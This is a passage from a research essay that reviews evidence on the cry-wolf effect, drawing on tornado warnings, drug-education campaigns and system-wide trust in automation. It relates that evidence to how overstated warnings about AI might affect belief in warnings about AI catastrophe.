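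The caution is justified because only 11% of the households the researchers tried to reach took part, and older people, women and white people were over-represented. A more serious problem is that everyone in a county shares the same official false-alarm ratio, so the 804 interviews covered at most 17 different ratios. The events ranged from false alarms to some of the strongest tornadoes on the scale, and the analysis did not adjust for strength. If the counties with low ratios happened to have more frightening storms, their residents would have sheltered more for that reason.

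For *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) ran four online surveys in the summer of 2016 with 4,162 adults in twelve southeastern states, the region where tornadoes kill the most Americans. They used postcodes to match each person with their county's false alarm record over the previous five years. On average, participants rated the frequency of false alarms at 39 out of 100, while the official false alarm ratio averaged 87% to 88%. About 30% of participants lived in counties where no warning in those five years had been followed by an observed tornado.

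People's estimates of how often warnings were false alarms had no correlation with the official figures (0.01 in both halves of the data, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Neither the official false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had acted on a warning. People who thought false alarms were more frequent were slightly more likely to say they had acted, which is the opposite of a cry-wolf effect.

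The last result is probably less strange than it looks. People who thought warnings were more accurate were also more likely to act, but beliefs about accuracy were almost unrelated to beliefs about false alarms. This is hard to explain if participants took the question about false alarms to mean the share of warnings that fail. Some may have been reporting only that they get a lot of warnings. People who live where sirens often sound have more occasions to take cover and also see more warnings after which nothing happens.

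Lim and colleagues asked people what they would do after a false alarm, and 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions. But 44% said they would be more critical of future warnings, and 55% said they would look for more information before acting. These answers are compatible, because a person can take a warning seriously and still check it. However, if the warning is for a tornado, checking may use up the few minutes people have to act.

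People in the southeastern United States reported far more relief and gratitude when a warning proved false than while they were under it. Embarrassment rose by only about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and anger hardly changed. This seems not to fit very well with Breznitz's suggestion, reported by Mackie, that people who act on a false alarm may feel foolish and think their effort was wasted.

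### Why the findings conflict

Both surveys found that residents do not know their county's ratio. The National Weather Service, which issues the warnings, had no way to tell the public when an alarm had been false, and did not actively publicise the annual figures. Most people also get too few warnings to work out the ratio themselves. The average participant in the survey by Lim and colleagues lived in a county with about 13 tornado warnings in five years, and may have slept through some of them.

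People also mean different things by "false alarm." The Weather Service counts a warning as a false alarm if nobody confirmed a tornado in the warned area during the warned period. When Trainor and colleagues asked residents to define the term, 41% described an alert that was reasonable but didn't come true as predicted, 35% described one given without good cause, and 7% described a test or a malfunction. About 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes.

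The official record is also a poor guide to a household's own experience. Forecasters used to warn whole counties. Sutter and Simmons give the typical area of a county struck by a tornado as about 1,000 square miles and the average area that a tornado damages as 0.3 square miles. If a quarter of warnings are followed by one tornado, the chance that a particular house is hit after a particular warning is roughly

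0.25 × 0.3 / 1,000 = 0.000075

or about 1 in 13,000. The smaller warning areas that forecasters adopted in 2007 raise this to between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 4,000. Nearly every warning is therefore followed by nothing at that address, whether the official record counts it as correct or not. If people reacted to each of those as a broken promise, hardly anyone would still take shelter. They evidently give forecasters credit for a tornado, or even a bad storm, somewhere nearby.

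A cry-wolf effect can occur even when residents do not know what share of warnings are false alarms. Someone who went down to the cellar for three false alarms last spring might move more slowly the fourth time, even if they could not say how many there had been. Broadcasters, employers and schools also decide how urgently to pass on a warning, so their experience of false alarms could affect people who have not paid attention to past warnings.

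The two surveys' results for the official ratio are harder to reconcile. In the 17 counties, a ten-point rise in the ratio went with an 18% fall in the odds of acting. In the southeastern surveys, the odds rose slightly, and the margins of error allow for a fall of only about 3% in one half of the data and 6% in the other. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. False alarms may matter more when the ratio is moderate. In the Southeast it was already so high that a rise from 85% to 95% may have made little practical difference. With only 17 counties in the earlier survey, it seems at least as likely that its result reflects something else about those places.

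Trainor and colleagues asked about an event from the past few weeks, usually a real tornado. Residents therefore remembered better what they had done, but a recent tornado may also have made them more forgiving of false alarms. The southeastern participants were recalling older storms, and some will have remembered acting more prudently than they did.

Death counts do not depend on people's memories, and they may reveal changes that a survey would miss. Very few people are in a tornado's path, and surveys cannot include those who ignored the warning and died. If false alarms affected only a small minority living in mobile homes, deaths could rise while the average survey response stayed the same, so the casualty figures and the southeastern surveys could both be accurate.

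Other research is similarly divided. According to Lim and colleagues, Ripberger and colleagues found in 2015 that false alarms and missed tornadoes both reduced people's trust in the Weather Service and their intentions to respond to future tornadoes. Jauernic and Van den Broeke found in 2017 that undergraduates in Nebraska who thought false alarms were more common were less likely to seek shelter. But in 2016 Lindell and colleagues found only a very weak link between experience of false alarms and plans to shelter, too small to distinguish from chance. Earlier studies of hurricanes and floods mostly found no effect.

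Most of this evidence is consistent with a small cry-wolf effect that varies from place to place, but not with one as strong as in the fable, where everyone ignores the alarm after two or three false ones. Even in the Southeast, where almost nine in ten warnings are false alarms, far more people said they did not act because the storm was no threat (1,341) than because they did not believe the alert (459). Another 868 said previous experience had led them to think they were not in danger, and for some of them that experience was presumably a false alarm.

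### Salting the roads

In an experiment, researchers can set the number of false alarms themselves, so differences between counties no longer matter. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided whether to salt a town's roads on a series of winter nights. Each night, they saw a forecast of the lowest temperature and advice from a computerised decision aid. They paid a large penalty if they left the roads untreated and the temperature fell below freezing. The researchers gave some groups more false alarms than others, with the aid recommending salt on nights when the temperature stayed above freezing.

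Participants who received more false alarms followed the advice less and made worse decisions, but the effect was moderate, and slightly reducing false alarms brought no significant improvement. Telling participants the probability of freezing helped more, improving both their compliance and their decisions. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), a press release about the experiment, adds that people are more likely to trust a warning that includes a probability.

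The parable of the boy who cried a 5% chance of wolf suggests that a warning can be justified even if the harm usually doesn't follow. If salting roads is worthwhile at a 20% chance of freezing, the salt will be unnecessary on about four out of five such nights, and only people who were told the probability will know to expect that.

However, the experiment tested probability forecasts under very favorable conditions. Participants could learn over many nights how reliable the probabilities were, because they found out each time whether the road would have frozen. They also had no reason to suspect the forecaster of exaggerating the risk to influence their decisions.

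In a 2023 online experiment described in Nautilus, Katharina Hembach-Stunden, Thomas Vorlaufer and Stefanie Engel compared the effects of false alarms and missed extreme seasons. Participants faced ten simulated seasons, each either normal or extreme, and could spend points on protection after seeing a forecast. Those whose forecasts tended to give false alarms spent less on protection than those with more accurate forecasts. Those whose forecasts tended to miss extreme seasons spent more, whether or not there was a warning, because they had stopped trusting forecasts of a safe season.

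This is a clear cry-wolf effect. People trust a forecaster's warnings less when he often overstates danger, and his reassurances less when he often understates it. But the participants risked only points, and people who have lost faith in a forecast may be more willing to gamble with points than with a house.

### From storms to technology

Weather forecasters issue the same kind of warning far more often than people who warn about a new technology. The Weather Service issued about 3,500 tornado warnings a year around 2000. A researcher who makes five predictions about AI may be talking about five different subjects, and a failed prediction may have come from someone else. Listeners therefore get less evidence about any one person and have less reason to lose patience with them.

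Tornado warnings used to last 41 minutes on average, and by the end a household knew whether it had been hit. Claims about job losses or political manipulation can take years to settle, and even then people may disagree about the answer. Residents could not accurately count one agency's failed tornado warnings, so people are unlikely to keep an accurate count of failed predictions about technology. They are more likely to hear about the failures from someone who has collected them to make a case, as Jones did with spam and Mars.

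Sheltering from a tornado also takes little time. Sutter and Simmons estimated that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings before forecasters shrank the warning areas, which is less than an hour per person. People may forgive many false alarms when they lose so little time to them. They might be less patient if a false warning had persuaded them to give up a useful product or close a business.

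Most important, forecasters are usually honest. They have little to gain from inventing a tornado, and most of their false alarms come from the limits of radar and of knowledge about storms. Eiser and White's imaginary plant managers likewise kept people's trust after an openly admitted false alarm. When someone has exaggerated, the audience can object to how that person treated the evidence as well as to the outcome. Some residents suspect even weather forecasters of dishonesty, and one told Trainor and colleagues that a false alarm meant "they lied to us". People who defined false alarms as unjustified were no less likely to take protective action than those who thought them reasonable mistakes, but people can define the term that way without accusing their local forecaster of lying.

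Because of these differences, failed warnings that are rare and hard to check should do less damage than failed tornado warnings, while dishonest ones that cost people money should do more. The tornado studies also don't test whether distrust carries over from one subject to another. They measure whether people who have heard false tornado warnings respond to the next tornado warning, but not whether they stop believing the same agency about hurricanes.

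## What exaggerated drug warnings did to belief in later ones

Drug education is a closer parallel to AI warnings than tornado warnings are. From the 1930s, American officials overstated the danger of marijuana, which large numbers of young people later tried. Officials and teachers also warned about heroin, which is far deadlier, and often covered both drugs in the same lesson or pamphlet. Students who had smoked marijuana, or lived with someone who had, could check the marijuana warning against experience, but they could not safely test the heroin warning. If exaggerating a smaller danger makes people discount a greater one, these students should have become less likely to believe the heroin warning.

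### What officials claimed about marijuana

Himmelstein (1983), in *From Killer Weed to Drop-Out Drug*, reviewed congressional hearings, federal reports and 121 magazine articles to see what Americans had heard about marijuana. The Federal Bureau of Narcotics, which dominated the discussion for thirty years, said that the drug destroyed users' self-control and released violent impulses. Harry Anslinger, the bureau's head, wrote in 1937 that users could become violently insane for a time. Of the 20 magazine articles between 1935 and 1940 that described any specific effect, 17 mentioned violence. As late as 1966, Anslinger's successor told a Senate committee that marijuana could lead to murder.

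By then, magazines and public figures such as the paediatrician Benjamin Spock were warning of almost the opposite, that frequent marijuana users lost their ambition. In the late 1930s, two anti-drug campaigners had written that opium killed ambition, whereas marijuana drove people to crime.

Himmelstein attributes much of the change to who the public thought was smoking marijuana. In the 1930s people associated it with Mexican labourers and other poor groups whom they already believed to be violent. By the mid-1960s they associated it with middle-class students. He argues that both warnings caught on without compelling evidence, so there is little doubt that people exaggerated.

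The change in users probably also made the exaggeration easier to discover. A magazine reader in 1937 was unlikely to know anyone who smoked marijuana, and had no easy way to check a story that the drug had led someone to murder. Thirty years later, the reader's children at university could see that their friends who smoked it did not commit murder. But Himmelstein studied what people published and said in public, so his articles cannot show how many readers believed such stories in 1937 or had stopped believing them by 1967.

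### The Shafer Commission

In 1972, the National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse, known as the Shafer Commission, said that marijuana education had been "notably ineffective", partly because educators had exaggerated the drug's effects and compared it inaccurately with opiates. It said that, as a result, many people had come to deny, consciously or not, "nearly all dangers associated with marihuana use".

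This claim is only about marijuana. The commissioners described someone who hears that the drug causes insanity, finds that it doesn't, and then refuses to believe that heavy use does any harm. They did not say that anyone had stopped fearing heroin. For AI, the equivalent would be a reader who learns that a story about deepfakes was exaggerated and then dismisses accurate reports about deepfakes. That would be a loss, but it wouldn't show that the reader had also discounted a warning about extinction.

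Where the commission made this claim, it also cited no evidence for it, such as a survey of people who had taken the lessons or a comparison with people who had received accurate ones. In the same passage, it mentioned that some educators instead thought drug lessons made children curious about drugs they would otherwise have left alone. Drug education would fail under either explanation, so its failure cannot show which is right.

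The complaint about opiates suggests that a false warning can also do damage when people still trust its source. Suppose a teacher says that marijuana and heroin are much alike, and a pupil then smokes marijuana without coming to harm. If he still believes that the two drugs are alike, he should conclude that heroin is fairly safe. A classmate who no longer believes anything the teacher says has no reason to think so, which leaves the pupil who kept some trust in more danger. The commission's remedy was to give young people a realistic comparison of the risks of marijuana with those of heroin, cocaine and amphetamines.

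In July 1979 Stephen Neal, a congressman from North Carolina, repeated much of the commission's argument about marijuana when he opened the hearing published as the House Select Committee on Narcotics Abuse and Control's *Health Consequences of Marihuana Abuse* (1979). He said that the government had lost young people's attention by trying to persuade them with inadequate science, and had made sound evidence about the drug harder to believe. Neal pointed out that the share of pupils who had used marijuana before the tenth grade had risen from 17% to 28% in four years. The rise shows that the warnings were not stopping people, but pupils may have believed them and still thought the pleasure worth the risk.

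### Scare films and resistance to "all advice"

In *Drug Education*, a staff paper for the Ford Foundation from the same period, Wald and Abrams claimed that distrust had spread from marijuana to other drugs. They wrote that educators had tried to stop all experimentation by stressing the horrors of addiction and treating every drug as leading to the same doom. In many cases, they said, this had caused "disrespect, skepticism, and resistance to all advice on drugs".

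Wald and Abrams said that virtually all experts agreed on this, but acknowledged that hard data on what drug programmes did to students were "virtually nonexistent". They observed that addiction and experimentation among the young had increased while schools were using scare tactics. But drug use rose in those years for many reasons, and it might have risen just as fast if every lesson had been accurate.

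Among the few figures Wald and Abrams give are those from a candid talk about drugs at a Massachusetts high school, reported by Norman Zinberg, a Harvard professor. Before the talk, 60% of the students said they would not try marijuana, and afterwards only 35% did. At a Temple University conference that presented all points of view, attitudes moved the other way, from favouring legalisation towards neutrality. Wald and Abrams thought that complete honesty might reduce the use of heroin and amphetamines while making students more comfortable about trying marijuana. Zinberg's figures fit the prediction about marijuana but do not cover heroin or amphetamine use, which matters more for spillover.

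Reviews of drug education films provided better evidence, at least that the films exaggerated. Time magazine reported on the National Coordinating Council on Drug Abuse Education and Information's study of 78 films and teaching aids. The study concluded that film-makers were so keen to scare children that they undermined their own message, distorting what scientists knew and ignoring what they did not know. Time also covered a larger assessment, in which the council evaluated 220 of the roughly 300 films available. It rated 31% unacceptable, 53% usable only with careful guidance, and 16%, or about 35 films, scientifically and conceptually acceptable.

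*Drug Abuse Films*, a 63-page collection of summaries and evaluations, considers each film's accuracy, the age of its audience, and whether it suits inner-city or suburban groups. Expert reviewers could tell whether a film was accurate, but their finding an error does not show that a fourteen-year-old would notice it or trust the next film less.

A few researchers asked pupils for their views. Wald and Abrams describe a semester-long programme taught by teachers and former addicts in two inner-city junior high schools, with a third school using ordinary lectures for comparison. Pupils in the programme thought that the films were "no good" and that they exaggerated how drug users behave. These pupils still did better on factual knowledge than those at the comparison school, much as Hovland and Weiss's students learned facts from sources they distrusted.

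In a separate survey at nine high schools, students watched drug films, and both users and non-users said they would probably go on as before. None of the six films the researchers examined had tempted a non-user to start. This is some evidence that the films didn't backfire, although it relies on what students said they would do. The result also suggests that accurate films might have changed little.

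### Programmes that changed nothing

Distrust explains a drug programme's failure only if pupils disbelieved the programme and those who disbelieved it responded less. A programme can also fail because pupils forget the lesson, or because they believe it but still accept a cigarette from a friend. An evaluation that measures only whether pupils used drugs cannot show which of these explanations is correct.

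In D.A.R.E. (Drug Abuse Resistance Education), police officers visit American classrooms to teach children to refuse drugs. *Project D.A.R.E. Outcome Effectiveness Revisited* (West and O'Neal, 2004) combined the evaluations published in scientific journals. The average effect on the use of alcohol, tobacco and illegal drugs was 0.023 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.04 to 0.08. An effect of that size would mean that the typical D.A.R.E. pupil did better than about 51% of pupils outside the programme, compared with 50% if the programme had no effect.

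Henry Barry, who reviewed the work for other doctors, complained that West and O'Neal did not say whether they had looked for unpublished studies and did not assess the quality of the studies they used. He still concluded that the programme was ineffective. Researchers tend to publish successes more readily than failures, so unpublished evaluations would be unlikely to change that conclusion.

The result can be hard to explain for people who blame exaggeration. If many pupils had rebelled against the lessons, pupils who took the lessons should have used more drugs, but the range includes at most a very small average increase. Some pupils might have rebelled while others became more cautious, cancelling out the effect, but a simpler explanation is that a series of classroom visits did little to change what teenagers did with their friends several years later.

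The National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign offers a better test, because researchers asked young people whether the advertisements exaggerated. Congress funded the campaign to discourage drug use, especially marijuana use, through television, radio and other advertising. From September 1999 to June 2004, it bought enough advertising for the average young person to see or hear roughly 2.5 advertisements a week.

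For *Evaluation of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign*, Orwin, Cadell and colleagues (2006) interviewed a national sample of young people and their parents. They recruited 8,117 people aged 9 to 18 in three groups and interviewed them again over the following years. Interviewers played real advertisements on a laptop and asked the young people which ones they remembered. The researchers then compared those who recalled more advertising with those who recalled less, adjusting for other differences between them.

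The evaluation of the ONDCP anti-drug media campaign found little evidence that it helped young people. Through most of the period, those who had seen more of the advertising went on to hold weaker anti-drug norms and to think marijuana use was more common among other young people. In the later part of the campaign, greater exposure may also have led more of them to start using marijuana. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *ONDCP Media Campaign* (2006) that the evaluation did not find the campaign effective in reducing youth drug use.

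But on average, the young people disagreed that the advertisements exaggerated the problem. Orwin and colleagues scored answers from −2 to +2, with positive scores for disagreement. The young people averaged 0.74 and parents averaged 1.11.

The campaign also became more frightening partway through. None of its television and radio advertising for young people was about the harmful consequences of drugs in the first half of 2001, but almost all of it was by 2003. In early 2002 about a fifth of this advertising linked drugs to terrorism, which a sceptical teenager might well have thought far-fetched. The score was 0.72 in 2001, 0.75 in 2002 and 0.72 in 2003, when it should have fallen if the heavier warnings had made young people suspicious. Young people's general opinion of the advertisements improved slightly.

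These averages could hide a minority who disbelieved all the advertisements, possibly including the teenagers who had tried marijuana and were best placed to judge. People also rated only some of the advertisements they remembered, and may have rated them generously out of politeness to an interviewer in their home. Even so, distrust is a poor explanation for weaker norms in an audience that mostly found the advertising credible. The results on norms suggest instead that a teenager who keeps seeing advertisements against marijuana may conclude that everyone else is smoking it.

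The campaign later adopted the slogan "Above the Influence" and linked staying off marijuana with independence and personal ambitions. Drug Policy Facts, a reference site, quotes an analysis by Michael Slater and colleagues in which young people exposed to the new version were less likely to start using the drug. They saw no sign of the harm that the earlier version might have done. Like the earlier evaluation, theirs relied on self-reports. Slater had also worked on a similar campaign, "Be Under Your Own Influence", so he had some stake in the idea. If the improvement was real, it seems to have come from changing the advertisements' appeal, not from correcting their facts. That would fit reactance at least as well as distrust.

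### Exaggerations that people believed

A British campaign against heroin in the 1980s shows that an audience can accept an exaggeration. *Just say know*, a history of drug education in that decade, reports that a market research company surveyed 700 people aged 13 to 20 before and after the campaign. Afterwards, 95% had heard of the campaign, and respondents said they were less likely to take heroin if a friend offered it. More of them also held the false belief that heroin use inevitably leads to death.

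The survey had no comparison group, so other news about heroin may have contributed to its results. But there is no sign that the grim tone made young people dismiss the message. Few of them would have known enough heroin users to discover that many survive for years. Anyone who learned this later might have felt deceived, and a survey taken just after the campaign would have missed that.

Teenagers may trust some drug warnings more than others. Popular Science's *The Science Of PSAs* (2013) reports that advertisers find it harder to make a convincing case against marijuana than against methamphetamine, where addiction and rotting teeth seem an immediate danger. Teenagers accept that marijuana's risks are real but think "they usually don't happen", which is about right for many of the risks. Someone who understood the 5% warning about the wolf would think the same way about the wolf. Teenagers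 can believe this about marijuana and still take a warning about a deadlier drug seriously.

An early survey of California schoolchildren found much the same habit with legal products. Wald and Abrams report that 46% of the pupils disbelieved the advertising for Compoz, sold as a sedative, but only 12% disbelieved Alka-Seltzer's. The advertisements came from different companies, so pupils had no single source to distrust, whereas the government is usually the source of all the warnings in public health campaigns.

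### Marijuana, heroin and cocaine

If disbelief in warnings about marijuana spreads to warnings about heroin and cocaine, fear of those drugs should fall when fear of marijuana falls. Monitoring the Future, the University of Michigan's annual survey of American school pupils, allows a rough test of this. Since 1975, its researchers have asked high school seniors how much people risk harming themselves by using various drugs.

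Pupils' belief in the dangers of some drug use fell at first. Between 1975 and 1978, the share who saw great risk in smoking marijuana regularly fell from about 43% to 35%. The share fell from 60% to 53% for trying heroin once or twice, and from 43% to 33% for trying cocaine. The argument about lost credibility predicts these declines, and these pupils had grown up with the scare films. But many Americans were also becoming more relaxed about drugs in general, which could have produced all three declines even if nobody had noticed that officials exaggerated. The share who saw great risk in regular heroin use hardly changed, and was close to nine in ten in both years.

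After that, views of the three drugs' risks no longer moved together. By 1985 the share who saw great risk in regular marijuana use had doubled to 70%, while the figure for trying heroin had slipped to 47% and the figure for cocaine was still about a third. Between 1991 and 1997 the marijuana figure fell again, from 79% to 58%. The cocaine figure fell by about 6 points, and the heroin figure rose slightly. Between 2005 and 2017 the marijuana figure halved, from 58% to 29%, while the heroin figure rose from 55% to 63% and the cocaine figure stayed at around half.

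A large spillover is hard to reconcile with the figures from those last twelve years. Suppose a quarter of the pupils who no longer feared marijuana had also stopped fearing heroin. The marijuana figure fell by 29 points, so that alone would have lowered the heroin figure by about 7. The heroin figure rose by 8, so something else would have had to raise it by about 15 points.

That is possible, because opioid overdoses were killing more Americans every year and pupils had very likely heard about it. The later fall in fear of marijuana may also have had little to do with exaggeration. States were legalising the drug, first for medical and then for recreational use, and a pupil could decide that it was safe without feeling that a teacher had lied. In that case there was no distrust to spread, so the figures do not test spillover. They show only that young people can change their minds about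 one drug without changing their minds about another.

Drug use shows a similar pattern. In 2025, 66% of final-year pupils reported abstaining from marijuana, alcohol and nicotine, according to *Reported use of most drugs remains low among U.S. teens*, from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse. The University of Michigan reported that 1.4% of them had used cocaine in the past year, up from 0.9% in 2024, and that heroin use had also risen slightly. But Richard Miech, who leads the survey, said the levels were "leagues below what they were decades ago". Long after most pupils stopped seeing regular marijuana use as a great risk, very few were trying the drugs that officials had once grouped with it. Prices, supply and changes in how teenagers spend their time could all have kept use low, so this is weaker evidence than pupils' answers about risk.

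Comparing pupils who smoke marijuana with those who don't would not settle the question either. The smokers might well see less danger in heroin, but pupils willing to try one illegal drug were probably less afraid of the others to begin with, so the difference would not show that discovering the teacher's exaggeration had changed their minds. Researchers would need to know what the pupils thought of both drugs, and of the teacher, before they first smoked.

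Heroin also differs from AI catastrophe because pupils who trusted no official could still read about overdoses or hear about a neighbour's son, which should have protected belief in the warning. Wald and Abrams describe free clinics that served young drug users, relied partly on their help, and did not preach against drugs. When the staff spread word that a particular drug or batch was having bad effects, its use sometimes dropped dramatically. Underground newspapers also printed laboratory analyses of street drugs for these users. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that people who had stopped listening to the government would still act on a warning from somebody they trusted. People independent of government speak about AI risk too, but nobody can point to an earlier extinction as proof.

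### Ecstasy, vaping and fentanyl

In September 2002, George Ricaurte and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University reported in the journal Science that a dose of ecstasy similar to what a person might take in one night had damaged dopamine cells in squirrel monkeys and baboons. They warned that users might be risking Parkinson's disease. A year later they retracted the paper because nearly all the animals had received methamphetamine from a mislabelled bottle.

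Critics of American drug policy emphasized the mistake, but it had no obvious effect on teenagers' views of ecstasy. In Monitoring the Future, the share of final-year pupils who saw great risk in trying ecstasy once or twice rose from 38% in 2000 to 56% in the spring before the retraction, and was 60% two years later. Few pupils read Science, and many who had heard that ecstasy damages the brain may not have known that this study was wrong. Most pupils probably never learned of the error, so the episode is weak evidence of how people respond to discovering one.

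Warnings about vaping have a similar history. In 2019 an outbreak of severe lung injuries put about 2,800 Americans in hospital, and many early warnings covered all vaping. Investigators traced most cases to vitamin E acetate, an oily additive in cannabis products mostly bought from informal sources. The early warnings may have been reasonable, since nobody yet knew the cause. But many adults still accept the broad warning and believe that nicotine vapes are at least as harmful as cigarettes, which the evidence does not support. Smokers who believe this have less reason to switch.

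Exaggerated and accurate warnings about fentanyl circulate together. Some American police forces and officials have said that an officer could overdose by brushing against the powder. Medical toxicologists said in 2017 that brief skin contact is very unlikely to poison anyone. Officials also warn, correctly, that a counterfeit pill may contain enough fentanyl to kill. People who use street drugs and have handled the powder without collapsing are well placed to notice that the claim about skin contact is wrong.

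No study seems to have tested whether people who learn that police exaggerated the danger of touching fentanyl then take police warnings about counterfeit pills less seriously. The research on D.A.R.E., the Media Campaign and the scare films doesn't isolate the effect of exaggerated marijuana warnings on belief in heroin warnings either. An experiment on fentanyl warnings would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show some drug users a police warning about touching the powder, followed by the toxicologists' correction, and show others an accurate police warning about handling it. Both groups would then see the same police warning about counterfeit pills, and the researchers could offer everyone free pill-testing strips and count how many people in each group took them.

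## Whether distrust spreads from one claim to another

For an exaggerated near-term warning to weaken a catastrophic one, distrust has to pass from one subject to the other. Often it also has to pass between people, since those who overstate present harms are frequently not the ones who warn of extinction. It might spread in three ways:

- Same speaker: listeners who catch a researcher exaggerating job losses trust him less about superintelligence.
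- Same group: they also trust his colleagues less, or other AI researchers who never mentioned jobs.
- Same category: they become suspicious of everyone who predicts a disaster, whoever the speaker and whatever the subject.

### Operators with several gauges

The most controlled experiments test trust in machines rather than in speakers. Psychologists who study automation ask whether an operator with several automated aids trusts each according to its own record (component-specific trust) or trusts them all equally (system-wide trust).

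Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people fly a simulated drone while watching two gauges. Each gauge had an aid that reported when it detected a fault, and participants could accept or ignore its reports. In the version that Keller and Rice published in 2010, the aids were right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time, according to Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* Participants formed a single impression of both aids instead of judging each separately, so they trusted a perfect aid less when the other made mistakes.

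With only two gauges, the faulty aid was half the system, so in 2010 Rice and Geels used four gauges, with one faulty aid and three perfect ones. They also removed the flying task, and their faulty aid missed real problems instead of raising false alarms. The faulty aid still lowered trust in the perfect ones. In *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) also used four gauges, with aids that were right either 70% or 100% of the time. They measured how often participants agreed with each aid. Participants performed better overall when they had information and feedback about the aids, but they still largely treated the aids as a single system.

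Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, raised the number of gauges to eight. One gauge's aid was right 70% of the time and the other seven aids were always right. They measured compliance, which is acting when an aid reports a fault, and reliance, which is leaving a gauge alone when its aid reports nothing. False alarms and missed faults both worsened responses to the seven perfect aids, but false alarms had the larger effect on both measures. A warning about technology that proves wrong is a false alarm, so false alarms are more relevant here than missed faults.

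If an operator gives every aid the average reliability of the set, she treats a perfect aid and one that is right 75% of the time as both 87.5% reliable, which underrates the perfect aid by 12.5 points. With seven perfect aids and one at 70%, the average is about 96%, so she underrates each perfect aid by about 4 points and overrates the faulty one by about 26. If an audience averaged AI warnings this way, one exaggerator in a large field would only slightly reduce trust in the careful speakers, and would get far more credit than he had earned. People may not average so neatly, since a false alarm is easier to notice than a long run of correct silence.

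### Oxygen masks and airline executives

Passengers know much less about an aircraft's equipment than these operators knew about their gauges. Winter, Rice and Reid, in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, asked 98 Europeans online to imagine a four-hour flight. In one version, the oxygen masks drop and the pilot explains that the automation has failed and there is no emergency. In the other, nothing goes wrong. Everyone then rated their trust in the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the video screen in the seat, from −3 to +3. People who had read about the failure trusted all of these devices less, and their trust in most of the others fell nearly as much as their trust in the masks.

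Rice and colleagues repeated the experiment with 94 Americans. They also gave 120 Americans a story about a rental car whose low-fuel light comes on when the tank is almost full. In *System Wide Trust*, Mehta and Rice told the mask story to 392 people, half American and half Indian, and added the pilot, co-pilot, flight attendants, maintenance manager and airline's chief executive to the list. Trust in these people also fell.

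The published effect in the table is the share of the variation in people's average ratings that the failure explains, after accounting for any other factors in the analysis. The last column converts this share into standard deviations, assuming equal group sizes.

| Study | What failed | Participants | Published effect | Gap in average trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter and colleagues | Oxygen masks | 98 | 0.09 | 0.6 |
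| Rice and colleagues | Oxygen masks | 94 | 0.37 | 1.5 |
| Rice and colleagues | Low-fuel light | 120 | 0.33 | 1.4 |
| Mehta and Rice, leaving out the masks | Oxygen masks | 392 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

Most of these effects are large for psychology, but the first three rows overstate how much distrust spreads because they include the device that failed. In the two experiments by Rice and colleagues, the loss of trust also varied a good deal between devices, so the masks and the fuel light probably account for much of the gap. The figure of 0.9 is the most useful because it covers only devices and people that had not failed.

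Participants also answered minutes after reading about a failure, while looking at a list that invited comparison. Nobody asked them again a month later or checked whether they booked with another airline.

Rice and colleagues found that age, income, education and fear of flying did not help predict whose distrust would spread most. The one useful predictor was how negatively people said they felt when automated devices fail, which accounted for about a fifth of the differences in how much trust people lost in the other devices. But people were asked about this after the story, so their answers may partly reflect annoyance with the imaginary masks. Mehta and Rice also found that emotion accounted for part of the lost trust.

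Winter and colleagues thought it somewhat illogical to connect the failed masks with the other equipment. That seems too harsh. Suppose a passenger thinks that 5% of airlines neglect maintenance, and that masks drop by mistake on one flight in 1,000 at those airlines and one in 10,000 elsewhere. When the masks drop, the probability that she is on a neglectful airline rises to

(0.05 × 0.001) / (0.05 × 0.001 + 0.95 × 0.0001) ≈ 34%

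She now has good reason to worry about the landing gear and to think less of the maintenance manager. Doubts about the video screen are harder to justify, but a neglectful airline may not have maintained that either.

Errors in different warnings about technology can also share a cause. If a research institute inflates its figures on job losses because nobody checks its reports, readers have reason to doubt its report on extinction too. They have much less reason to doubt it if the figures are wrong because a researcher misread one table.

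### When people keep the parts separate

The earliest experiments on the subject found that distrust did not spread. In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, one of which sometimes failed. The operators lost trust in the faulty subsystem but not in the other two. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) note in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* that Lee and Moray's experiments ran over several days, whereas most later ones took about an hour. People may start with one opinion of a whole system and form separate opinions of its parts as they learn more.

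Workload may also affect whether distrust spreads. In the experiments where it did, people often had a deadline, a difficult task or a second task, which gave them reason to rely on one rough judgement. Most news readers have no deadline, but they also don't spend several days studying AI researchers' records.

Making the parts of a system look different has not stopped distrust from spreading between them. According to Lopez and colleagues, one team gave people four drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape, and distrust of one still spread to the others, perhaps because people still saw them all as drones. Another team gave people feedback on every component, and people trusted the components to different degrees, but one bad component still lowered trust in the good ones.

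Lopez and colleagues had 82 students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated house, either by hand or by asking a voice assistant. Some students had one assistant for the whole house, and others had a different one, with its own name and voice, for each room. The assistants always succeeded at first, but then the living-room lights began to fail 40% of the time, with the assistant announcing each failure.

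With four voices, average trust in the living-room lights fell from 45 to 24 out of 100, and trust in the lights in the other rooms barely changed. With one voice, trust in the living-room lights fell from 47 to 21, but trust in the bedroom lights rose from 45 to 68, and trust in the kitchen and dining-room lights rose almost as much.

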